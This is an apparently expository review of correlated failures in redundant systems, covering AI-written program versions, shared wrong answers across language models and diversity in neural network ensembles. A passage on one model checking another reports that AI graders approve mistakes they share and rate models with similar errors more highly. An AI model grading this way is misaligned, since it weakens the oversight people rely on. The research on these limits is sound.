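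As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random test cases, and 48 of the 69 did. Twelve of the other attempts produced no usable program file, five programs crashed and four gave a wrong output. All six of Cursor's programs passed, compared with 10 of OpenCode's 18.

The researchers ran the 48 versions on a million random inputs. They counted failures as in 1986, but against their own reference program. Twenty-seven versions never failed. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently at their observed rates, so the researchers rejected independence.

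The observed number is 3.7 times the expected one, compared with about ten times in 1986. This does not mean that the overlap was smaller, because one very poor version failed on 10,469 inputs, which raised the number of coincidences expected by chance. The count also does not distinguish an input on which two versions fail from one on which eighteen fail. The excess is much larger within each language. The 13 Pascal programs were expected to fail together on about 2.7 inputs by chance and did so on 419. The Python programs also failed together on 419 inputs, as did the Rust programs.

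The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs, and that 16 of those 18 failed on no others.

### One geometric mistake in three languages

Two of the fifteen launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. To check this, a program needs to find the smallest circle that contains the points. Many of the programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points (the circumcircle).

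The two circles are the same if the triangle has no angle above 90 degrees. If one angle is larger than that, the circumcircle is larger than necessary. For example, a circle of radius 4 centred on the origin contains the points (−4, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 1), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 8.5. If the specified radius is 5, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they don't.

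The acceptance test was unlikely to expose this, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million will pass 200 random cases about 92% of the time.

Changing the programming language did not help, because the mistake is in the geometry, and the wrong formula gives the same wrong answer in Pascal, Python and Rust. The table counts the pairs of versions that failed on exactly the same inputs. The figures for pairs written in the same language are calculated from the published totals.

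| Pairs of versions | Number of pairs | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Same language | 367 | 40 (10.9%) |
| Different languages | 761 | 81 (10.6%) |
| Same agent | 221 | 34 (15.4%) |
| Different agents | 907 | 87 (9.6%) |

Most of the remaining pairs include a version that never failed. Using two different agents reduced the share of identical failures by about a third, while using two languages made almost no difference. Littlewood and Miller's model explains the language result, since two languages count as different methods only if they change which inputs are difficult. Choosing a good agent mattered more than mixing agents, because none of the 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance test failed afterwards.

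Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weak points in the specification. This explanation fits some of the rarer failures better than it fits the circle mistake, because the question about the circle has only one sensible reading. Those rarer failures involve two conditions on an angle that a program can measure from either side. The two measurements are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the comparison function allows a margin proportional to the numbers it compares, so borderline cases can come out differently. The versions written with Gemini 3.1 Pro used the opposite side from the reference program, and the researchers counted the disagreements as failures.

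### How much voting helped

Ron and his co-authors formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and had each group vote. The mean number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. They consider this the best evidence so far that having coding agents write several versions can help engineers in practice.

Most of this gain comes from outvoting one bad program. The 48 versions failed about 18,600 times in total, and the worst one accounts for 10,469 of those failures. Recalculating the means without it gives a much smaller improvement:

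| Versions included | Mean failures, single version | Mean failures, majority of three | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 387 | 131 | 66% |
| All except the worst | 173 | 123 | 29% |

The worst version was also included by luck, since a program that fails on about 1% of inputs passes an acceptance test of 200 random cases only about one time in eight. On another occasion it would probably have failed the test and been excluded, and the paper would have reported the results in the second row.

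Voting removed the risk of choosing the worst version, which failed 10,469 times, while no group of three failed more than 419 times. But voting gives weak protection against the circle mistake. On each of the 419 inputs, 18 of the 48 versions fail, so the estimated difficulty θ is 18/48, or 0.375. Eckhardt and Lee's formula for a majority of three, 3θ² − 2θ³, then gives a failure probability of about 0.32. The actual figure is 0.31, because 5,406 of the groups contain at least two of the 18 faulty versions. If more than half of the programs had contained the mistake, voting would have made these failures more frequent.

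The average AI-written version failed less often than the average student's, which failed 702 times in a million. But the average group of three students' programs failed only 37 times in a million, compared with 131 for the average AI-written group. This comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different reference programs and may have drawn their random inputs differently, but it suggests that the students' mistakes were more varied.

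The agents ran models from the GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, Claude 4.5 and 4.6, and Gemini 2.5 and 3 generations, along with Cursor's own models and open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models. Each combination also wrote only one program, so the experiment can't show how much a second program from the same combination would have differed.

### Twelve models and 224 contest problems

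In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) asked each model for several attempts at each of 224 programming contest problems. They started with 1,651 problems and removed those that were too hard, too easy or too short to reveal differences between programs, plus six with more than one correct output.

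Twelve models wrote programs in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. The researchers used three prompting styles: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step before writing the code, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model made five attempts at every combination of problem, language and style, about 200,000 programs in total. The researchers discarded the 41% that failed any of three basic tests. About two thirds of the rest passed all the other tests.

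They measured the benefit of voting with what they call *redundancy effectiveness*. It is the share of the gain that independent failures would have brought which voting actually achieves:

effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of the versions) / (reliability of the vote if failures were independent − average reliability of the versions)

Here a program is reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. Suppose three programs each fail one of ten tests, so none is reliable. If failures were independent, a majority vote would pass any given test with probability 0.972, and all ten with probability 0.972^10, or about 0.75. If all three programs fail the same test, the vote fails it too, and the effectiveness is zero. If they fail different tests, the vote passes all ten, and the effectiveness is 1/0.75, or about 1.3, which is better than independence. Because a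 single group of programs can give such extreme values, Nogueira and colleagues add up the gains over many groups before dividing.

Overall, effectiveness was 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one version to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The 0.88 probably covers only the ordinary tests, because only about 68% of the programs that passed the filter were fully correct on all the tests, which included edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

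### What the model, the language and the prompt contributed

The researchers compared groups of versions that shared one feature with groups in which that feature varied. The mixed groups had an effectiveness of 0.44 in every case.

| Feature that all versions share | Effectiveness, three versions | Effectiveness, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
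| Prompting style | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Mixing models therefore brought the largest improvement. Mixing languages added 0.07, and mixing prompting styles added 0.03 or less, even though one style explicitly asked for unconventional solutions. The definition of a mixed group was lenient, requiring only two different models among the three programs, so two programs could come from the same model.

Groups built from one model were nevertheless more reliable on average than mixed groups (0.94 compared with 0.91 for five versions), because strong models had more programs left after the basic tests and so made up more of the single-model groups. No combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98 alone. The best pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached 0.97.

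Nogueira and colleagues counted the tests that both programs in a pair failed and compared this with the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail 4 tests out of 10, they should share 1.6 failures on average. The researchers then divided the excess by its standard deviation, which is 0.8 in this example, so two programs with the same four failures score 3. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, and they conclude that failures become more alike on edge cases. But part of the increase comes from the number of tests, because the score for a given correlation grows as tests are added. Each problem had 10 ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases, and this difference alone would raise a score of 2.04 to about 3.0.

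Some pairs of models overlapped much less than others. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had an overlap of only 0.80 on ordinary tests, and groups of five programs from these two models reached an effectiveness of 0.69. At the other extreme, a vote among five programs from two of the weaker models, Ministral 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder, was less reliable than the average single program.

The researchers also read about 650 of the partly correct programs. On a problem about whether equal values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had the same underlying flaw of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, instead of its layout. On another problem, 254 programs ran out of time because they repeated a step many times where a direct formula would do, and 209 of these came from four models. Programs can therefore share a misconception without failing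 on the same tests, as the cosine mistake showed in 1986. This is better for a voting system than programs failing together, but more of them might fail together on a different set of inputs.

The twelve models included GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers say they left out the largest models, partly because of cost. Most of the models they tested are older or smaller than those in the launch interceptor study, and their developers have since released newer ones.

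### When two models give the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions allow much larger comparisons because public leaderboards already hold the answers of hundreds of models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

On the Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

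This kind of agreement is especially harmful to a voting system. An operator can notice when three models choose three different wrong options, but if two of them choose the same one, the system returns it as the answer. The measure does not show how often both models are wrong. Random choices are also a low baseline for agreement, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all wrong answers alike.

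Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA, which takes account of how accurate the models are. Two models that are each right 95% of the time will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. CAPA subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy and divides by the largest excess possible:

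CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3), so their expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. CAPA is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. The full version uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options, so a narrow preference counts for less than a confident one.

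Both measures matter when one model checks the work of another, because a checker that makes the same mistake will approve it. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded the others without an answer key, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. Goel and colleagues found that all nine models they used as graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One grader, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a more accurate Llama model as 67% correct.

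### Different developers and different architectures

Choosing models from different companies may make their errors only somewhat more independent. In the Hugging Face data, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs if they came from the same company, and 7.6 points more often if they had the same underlying architecture. But a typical pair that shared neither still gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. On Helm, where architecture was often unknown, having the same company added only 2.2 points, while raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added 5.5.

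Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. Harder questions explained little of the trend. A preliminary analysis suggested that using models based on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design of most language models, may not be enough to make errors more varied.

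This seems to conflict with Nogueira and colleagues, who found that the stronger models' programs had less in common with those of other models. Both results may be right because the studies used different measures. In the programming study, weak models shared simple faults, such as slow loops, that the strongest models avoided. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, and a model that no longer makes careless mistakes may still choose the tempting ones. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, since two good models that both answer correctly where the key is wrong will appear to share a mistake.

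Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted correlations into a number of independent votes. His nine models came from seven developers and judged whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k models have an average error correlation of r, a standard formula from survey statistics gives their worth in independent votes:

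effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9/4.13). Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. However, the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

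The vote did worse than the best single model on two of the three sets of sentences that Kohli used, and only 0.2 points better on the third. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for a vote among fifteen models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

| Questions | Models voting | Accuracy of the vote | Best single model |
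|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Sentence pairs, AlphaNLI | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The last column is somewhat unfair to voting, because the researchers could identify the best model only after comparing the answers with the key. A user without a key might have picked a worse one. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the fifteen models was right, but a majority vote doesn't show which one.

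Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor of shared failures than which company made the models. They tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they measured how often both models gave the same wrong answer, out of the cases where at least one was wrong. To correct for wrong options that many models choose, they used the wrong answers of the other 36 models to estimate how much agreement to expect on each question.

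They then had each model answer 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shorten two models' texts together. Texts with similar patterns compress better together. After correcting for how often each character appeared, the researchers found that average excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the fifth of pairs with the most similar texts and 0.086 for the fifth with the least similar. When they compared the texts by meaning instead, the two figures were almost the same (0.141 and 0.139). The link between compression similarity and shared errors had the same direction on all ten benchmarks but was clearly different from zero on only four. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing models this way produces a better ensemble, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

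### Models as methods with similar difficulties

In Littlewood and Miller's terms, a language model is a method, since the same request can produce a different program or answer each time. How often two outputs from one model fail together depends on the variance of that model's difficulty function. For outputs from two models, it depends on the covariance of their difficulty functions.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested fifteen small models, each of which made repeated rough estimates of unknown quantities. The errors of two estimates had a correlation of 0.906 when they came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. If all the estimates are equally accurate, averaging two from the same model reduces the variance of the error by about 5%, and averaging two from different models reduces it by about 20%, compared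 with 50% if the errors were independent. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families.

Different models thus behave like methods whose difficulties are strongly positively correlated. This explains why mixing models raised redundancy effectiveness only from about a quarter to 0.44. It also explains why the mixture could do worse than the best single model, since a second method helps only if it succeeds often enough on the demands where the first fails.

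Kohli argues that the correlation goes well beyond shared difficulty, which by his calculation explains only 7% of the gap between the nine-model vote and a vote of independent models. But he measures difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and a sentence that is easy for people can still be difficult, in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, for most models. The circle question was a similar case for programs. It was unambiguous to a reader, but more than a third of the versions handled it incorrectly.

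People's errors seem to overlap less than AI models' errors, at least in forecasting. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. The human figures come from different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Forcing the models to work in different ways can reduce the overlap in their errors. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a system in which language models translate programming tasks into formal specifications, which a computer can compare. The researchers designed two specification languages to make errors differ, and measured how often a pair of specifications was wrong in the same way. When the pair used one of each of the new languages instead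 of sharing one ordinary language, the rate fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on the HumanEval+ tasks, a reduction of about an eighth, and from 10.1% to 5.7% on the LiveCodeBench tasks, a reduction of over two fifths.

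## Ensembles of neural networks: measuring diversity and training for it

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its output for each input. Gradient training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each of which reduces the network's error on some of the training examples. Engineers usually build an ensemble by training the same design on the same data several times, starting from different random weights, and averaging the outputs. The result is called a *deep ensemble*.

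In the Eckhardt–Lee model's terms, the networks are versions drawn from one method. The software versions varied because their programmers differed, but the networks vary only because of their random starting weights and the random order of the training examples.

### Why separately trained networks learn the same shortcut

Many settings of the weights may fit the training data equally well, and gradient training tends to find one that amounts to a simple rule, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A rule based only on colour fails only on polar bears, while a more complicated rule based on shape would be almost perfect.

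To see which kind of rule networks learn, Shah and colleagues built artificial datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. For one feature, a single straight cut separated the two classes. Along each of the others, the classes alternated in five or seven bands, so the boundary needed four or six straight pieces. After training, they shuffled the values of the simplest feature among the test examples, so that it no longer predicted the label, and accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Shuffling all the complex features instead made almost no difference, because the networks had ignored them.

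The same thing happened with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck. Either the digit or the vehicle was enough to identify the class, but the networks used only the digit. In another dataset, the simple feature carried no information for 10% of the examples, so a rule based on it could be right at most 95% of the time. A rule based on the complex features could have reached 100% accuracy, but the networks still relied on the simple one.

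Shah and colleagues proved the effect for a small network with one hidden layer on a simplified dataset, and *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gave a more general definition and proof for such networks. Most of the evidence for such extreme bias comes from artificial data, where researchers know which features exist, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that it holds more widely. Photographs provide some support. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites an experiment in which filtering the training images made image classifiers much worse on the test images, because the classifiers had depended on surface patterns.

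The pump rule in the reactor example is a simple rule of this kind. If gradient training finds it from nearly every random start, the difficulty function is close to 1 on every input where the rule gives the wrong answer, so adding more networks hardly helps on those inputs. Shah and colleagues also found that ensembles did not remove simplicity bias on their datasets.

### The ambiguity decomposition

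For models that predict a number, Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby showed in 1994 exactly how much an ensemble gains when its members disagree. Let y be the true value, qᵢ the prediction of member i, and q̄ the average of the members' predictions, which is the ensemble's output. Each member's error splits into two parts:

qᵢ − y = (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y)

Square both sides and average over the members:

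average of (qᵢ − y)² = average of (qᵢ − q̄)² + (q̄ − y)² + 2(q̄ − y) × average of (qᵢ − q̄)

The last term is zero, because deviations from an average always average to zero. Rearranging gives the *ambiguity decomposition*:

ensemble squared error = average member squared error − average squared spread around the ensemble

Suppose the true value is 10 and two models make these predictions:

| Predictions | Ensemble's output | Average member error | Spread | Ensemble error |
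|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 13 | 12.5 | (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| 8 and 13 | 10.5 | (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5 | 6.25 | 0.25 |

The members are equally good in both rows. In the second row their errors have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so the ensemble's error is 25 times smaller.

The spread can't be negative, so the ensemble is never worse than its average member, but it can be worse than its best one. If two models predict 10 and 13 and one of them is exactly right, the ensemble's error is 2.25. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, complain that people often cite the decomposition as the reason all ensembles work, when it holds only for squared error and a simple average.

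Wood and colleagues extend it to other error measures, provided that the ensemble combines its members' outputs with a rule that matches the measure. For classifiers, a common measure is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. The matching rule multiplies the members' probabilities for each class, takes the nth root for n members, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two models assign probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97 to one of two classes, this rule gives about 0.90, while a simple average gives 0.835.

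They then average over everything that is random in training, including the starting weights. *Bias* is the error of a model's average prediction over all possible training runs, and *variance* is how much single runs scatter around that average. Apart from noise in the labels:

expected ensemble error = average bias + average variance − diversity

Diversity here is the expected spread of the members' predictions. Increasing it lowers the ensemble's expected error if bias and variance stay the same, but a change that increases diversity usually changes them too. Wood and colleagues compared ensembles of networks with 20 hidden units and with 100 at recognising handwritten digits. The small networks were more diverse, but the large ones had so much less bias and variance that their ensemble performed better.

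If all members come from the same training method, diversity can be at most the average variance, and the ensemble has the same bias as a single member. A shortcut that every run learns is part of that bias, so averaging more runs does not remove it. When the members come from different methods, the ensemble's bias is lower than the average of the members' biases. Suppose the true value is again 10, and runs of method A average 12 while runs of method B average 9. Their biases, measured as squared errors, are 4 and 1, which average 2.5. The mean of 12 and 9 is 10.5, so the mixture's bias is 0.25. As with a mixed pair of software versions, the mixture is guaranteed to do better than the average of the two methods, but not better than the best one.

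### Measuring diversity when classifiers vote

A majority vote has no such decomposition. Suppose three classifiers answer "dangerous", "dangerous" and "safe". If the state is dangerous, the vote is right although a third of the members are wrong, so disagreement has helped. If the state is safe, the vote is wrong although only two thirds of the members are, so the same disagreement has done harm. Wood and colleagues prove that the gain or loss from combining classifiers, counted in wrong answers, always depends on the true label, so no measure of disagreement alone can predict it.

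In 2003 Ludmila Kuncheva and Christopher Whitaker compared ten measures of classifier diversity, some of which use the true labels. One of them, "difficulty", is the variance over all inputs of the share of classifiers that answer correctly. The share that fails has the same variance, so the measure estimates the variance of the difficulty function, which is the excess term in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. With only a few classifiers the estimate tends to be too high, because chance alone makes the shares differ between inputs.

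Another measure came directly from research on software. Derek Partridge and Wojtek Krzanowski treated trained neural networks as versions of one program and defined *generalised diversity*:

generalised diversity = 1 − P(two random versions both fail) / P(one random version fails)

The fraction is the chance that a second version fails on a demand that has already defeated the first. Generalised diversity is 0 if versions always fail together and 1 if they never do. Suppose three classifiers answer ten questions, and each gets two wrong:

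| | All miss the same two | No question missed twice |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the share that fails | 0.16 | 0.027 |
| Generalised diversity | 0 | 1 |
| Errors of the majority vote | 2 | 0 |

Real cases lie between these extremes and are harder to interpret. Knight and Leveson's launch interceptor programs each failed 702 times in a million inputs on average, and pairs of them failed together about 13 times in a million, which gives a nearly perfect generalised diversity of 0.98. However, two independent programs with that failure rate would fail together less than once in a million inputs.

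Kuncheva and Whitaker judged each diversity measure by how closely it followed the ensemble's performance. According to Wood and colleagues, no measure was more successful than the rest, and researchers were still proposing new ones almost 20 years later.

### Turning the spread into a training penalty

Since spread reduces the ensemble's error, training could reward it. Yong Liu and Xin Yao did this in 1999 with *negative correlation learning*. They train all the networks at the same time and add a penalty to each network's error:

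penalty for member i = (qᵢ − q̄) × sum of the other members' deviations from q̄

The penalty is positive when a network deviates from the average in the same direction as the others do, and negative when it deviates in the opposite direction. All the deviations together sum to zero, so those of the other members sum to −(qᵢ − q̄). The penalty is therefore −(qᵢ − q̄)², the member's own term in the spread with a minus sign. If λ is the weight on the penalty, the networks together minimise, apart from a scaling factor:

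average member error − λ × spread

At λ = 0 this is ordinary separate training. At λ = 1 it equals the ensemble's error, so the networks train as if they were one large model, which is called joint training. Values in between change each network's target. In the first row of the earlier table, both predictions are too high and the ensemble is 2.5 above the true value of 10. With λ = 0.5, the training step moves each network towards 7.5 instead, to offset the ensemble's error, but with half the usual strength.

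A weight λ of 1 or more on diversity can let the individual networks get worse without penalty. Suppose two networks predict 10 − d and 10 + d when the true value is 10. Their average error and their spread are both d², and the ensemble's prediction is exactly right. Training minimises the average error minus λ times the spread, which is (1 − λ)d². At λ = 1 this is zero for every d, so nothing stops the networks from drifting apart. At λ = 1.5 it is −0.5d², and training can lower it without limit by increasing d, which makes both networks worse. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) prove that the minimised quantity has no lower limit at any weight above 1, for a broad class of error measures.

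Jeffares and colleagues compared joint training with separate training for eight network designs on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. Joint training did worse for all eight, even though it minimises the quantity on which users will judge the ensemble. The table gives the ensemble's accuracy on the test photographs for four of the designs.

| Design | Networks in the ensemble | Trained separately | Trained jointly |
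|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.11% | 68.91% |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.10% | 62.74% |
| DenseNet | 3 | 70.62% | 60.81% |
| SqueezeNet | 5 | 56.25% | 42.69% |

They attribute this to "learner collusion", a side effect of the arithmetic that involves no intent. Training can create spread simply by adding 5 to every prediction of one network and subtracting 5 from every prediction of another. The offsets cancel in the average, so the spread is large even though the networks haven't learned anything different from each other.

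Jeffares and colleagues looked for such offsets in ensembles trained to predict numbers from four tables of data. They shifted each network's predictions by a constant so that its average matched the ensemble's, which leaves the ensemble's output unchanged. In jointly trained ensembles, this removed about half of the apparent diversity. When they left out some networks at random during testing, the error hardly rose for most values of λ. It rose sharply for ensembles trained with λ near 1, because the remaining networks' offsets no longer cancelled. The ensembles trained with λ near 1 therefore lose the main benefit of redundancy, since they need every member to work.

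Performance also dropped more from training data to new data in the jointly trained ensembles than in separately trained ones. The damage appeared mostly as λ approached 1, and Jeffares and colleagues think partial joint training may deserve more study.

### Small networks gain from the penalty and large ones lose

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested moderate weights in a much larger experiment. They trained 574 ensembles with four penalties, each of which could reward or discourage diversity. The experiment used image datasets of several sizes and both small and large networks.

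| | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding diversity | Improved 73% of 86 ensembles | Worsened 61% of 134 ensembles, no significant change in another 29% |
| Discouraging diversity | Worsened 56% of 82 ensembles | Equal or better results in 74% of 149 ensembles |

On ImageNet, three ResNet-18 networks trained separately reached 71.49% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 71.10% with a weight of 0.5 on diversity, and to 70.16% with a weight of 0.9. These weights are on the same scale as λ for joint training, and Jeffares and colleagues found a much larger drop of five points at a weight of 1. The two studies differ in the number of networks and in training details, but together they suggest that most of the harm occurs when the weight is close to 1, which is full joint training.

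Abe and colleagues blame predictions that are already right. Suppose that two large networks each give the correct class a probability of 0.99. Neither probability can rise above 1, so the networks can become much more different only if at least one becomes less confident. If one falls to 0.6, their average falls to 0.795. Numerical predictions have no such ceiling, and one model's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. This fits their finding that the penalty can help large networks that predict numbers.

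A penalty that made the networks disagree only on inputs they would otherwise get wrong would avoid this problem. To check whether theirs did, Abe and colleagues took the test images on which it had produced the most disagreement and looked at how an ordinary ensemble classified them. The ordinary ensemble was right on most of them. The same was true for small networks, though these have more to gain from disagreement because they make more mistakes and are less confident. Abe and colleagues point out that a method that created disagreement only on errors would amount to a perfect error detector.

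The penalty also can't remove a shortcut that works on all the training data. In the plant's records, the temperature rule and the pump rule always give the same answer, so a network that switches from one to the other gets no reward for disagreeing. Networks can disagree on these records only if one is less sure of a correct answer or gets one wrong. DivDis and D-BAT avoid this by measuring disagreement on unlabelled inputs from outside the training conditions.

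### Changing how the networks are trained

Engineers can also force diversity by changing the training method instead of adding a penalty. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) ran the closest test of this, using image classifiers. They collected 82 models and compared them with one typical network, a ResNet-50 trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. For the main analysis they kept only models with accuracy between 74% and 78%, which is roughly like choosing methods of equal merit.

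For each pair, they counted the images that exactly one of the two models classified correctly, and measured the pair's accuracy when its outputs were averaged. The ResNet-50 alone reached 76.20%.

| Second model | Main difference from the ResNet-50 | Accuracy alone | Only one of the two right | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random start | 76.20% | 8.5% | 77.31% |
| ResNet-50, label smoothing 0.2 | One training setting | 76.24% | 9.1% | 77.44% |
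| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 76.88% | 11.4% | 78.65% |
| SimCLR | Training objective | 75.60% | 12.8% | 78.35% |
| CLIP-S | Objective and data | 75.67% | 16.9% | 80.42% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Objective and data | 75.50% | 23.0% | 83.42% |

CLIP and ALIGN learn by matching images to text from large collections, and ALIGN in its "zero-shot" form receives no ImageNet labels. Pairing ALIGN with the ResNet-50 brought a gain of about seven percentage points, compared with about one for a retrained copy. If two models of this accuracy made independent errors, exactly one of them would be right on about 37% of images. The most different pair fell below that figure, so its errors were still positively correlated.

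Changing a training setting diversified these networks about as little as changing the programming language diversified the coding agents. The training data seems to matter most, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because each step down the table may change several things at once. More data of the same kind was not enough to make the networks differ much. ViT-S/16, which has a different architecture and was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, differed from the ResNet-50 on only 12.5% of images.

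Averaging the models' predictions corrected errors because each model tended to be more confident on images that only it got right. CLIP-S was better on human-made objects and the ResNet-50 on nature. Retrained copies showed no such pattern, so averaging was less likely to give the right answer when they disagreed.

A weaker model can also help. Zero-shot CLIP-S reaches only 63%, but adding it raised the ResNet-50's accuracy to about 78%. However, adding the ResNet-50 to much stronger models lowered their accuracy, from 90.24% to 88.97% for a model called MPL and from 88.93% to 88.40% for ViT-G/14. As with software, the second model has to be right often enough where the first is wrong to make up for the mistakes it adds.

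Abe and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from over 1,000 ensembles of existing models. Among ensembles whose members were equally good on average, those that mixed architectures did slightly better than those made of copies of one architecture. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest models, even though those models made nearly the same predictions. The same ranking held on test images that differed from the training data, such as corrupted ImageNet photographs. Among ensembles of decision trees, by contrast, the most diverse one was the best.

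Neither study included a test designed to make a shortcut shared by all the members fail. Average accuracy on ordinary images is weak evidence about that case, because a shared shortcut does not lower accuracy as long as it keeps working.

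## DivDis: several hypotheses, then a choice between them

Training data are *underspecified* when several rules fit them equally well. Suppose that in a set of labelled photographs every waterbird stands in front of water and every landbird in front of land. One rule classifies the birds by their bodies and another by the background, and both are right on every photograph. Testing on held-out data of the same kind, or collecting more of it, cannot separate the two rules, as with the temperature and pump rules in the reactor example. The labels don't favour either rule, so if a training method uses only these labels, its own biases determine which one it learns. Because of simplicity bias, this is often the background rule.

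D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, described this as a general problem for machine learning. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give a medical example. In one set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain as treatment. A classifier can score well by detecting drains, but it will then miss untreated patients.

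Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, supplements the labelled data with unlabelled target inputs, such as bird photographs in which some backgrounds do not match the bird, and a little guidance for choosing between rules, often a few labels. They first published the method in February 2022 and presented the final version at the ICLR conference in 2023, so they tested it with the networks and against the rival methods of that time.

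### Training heads that disagree

DivDis trains one network with several output layers, called *heads*. The heads share the rest of the network, which turns an image into a list of features, and each head computes its own answer from those features. Extra heads add few weights. In one experiment, going from two heads to four raised the total only from 3,428 to 3,496.

Each training step uses one batch of labelled examples and one batch of unlabelled target inputs, which makes it about twice as expensive as an ordinary step. Training minimises this sum:

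Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is head i, and engineers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The three terms are:

- L_xent(fᵢ), the cross-entropy of head i on the labelled examples. It makes every head fit the training labels.
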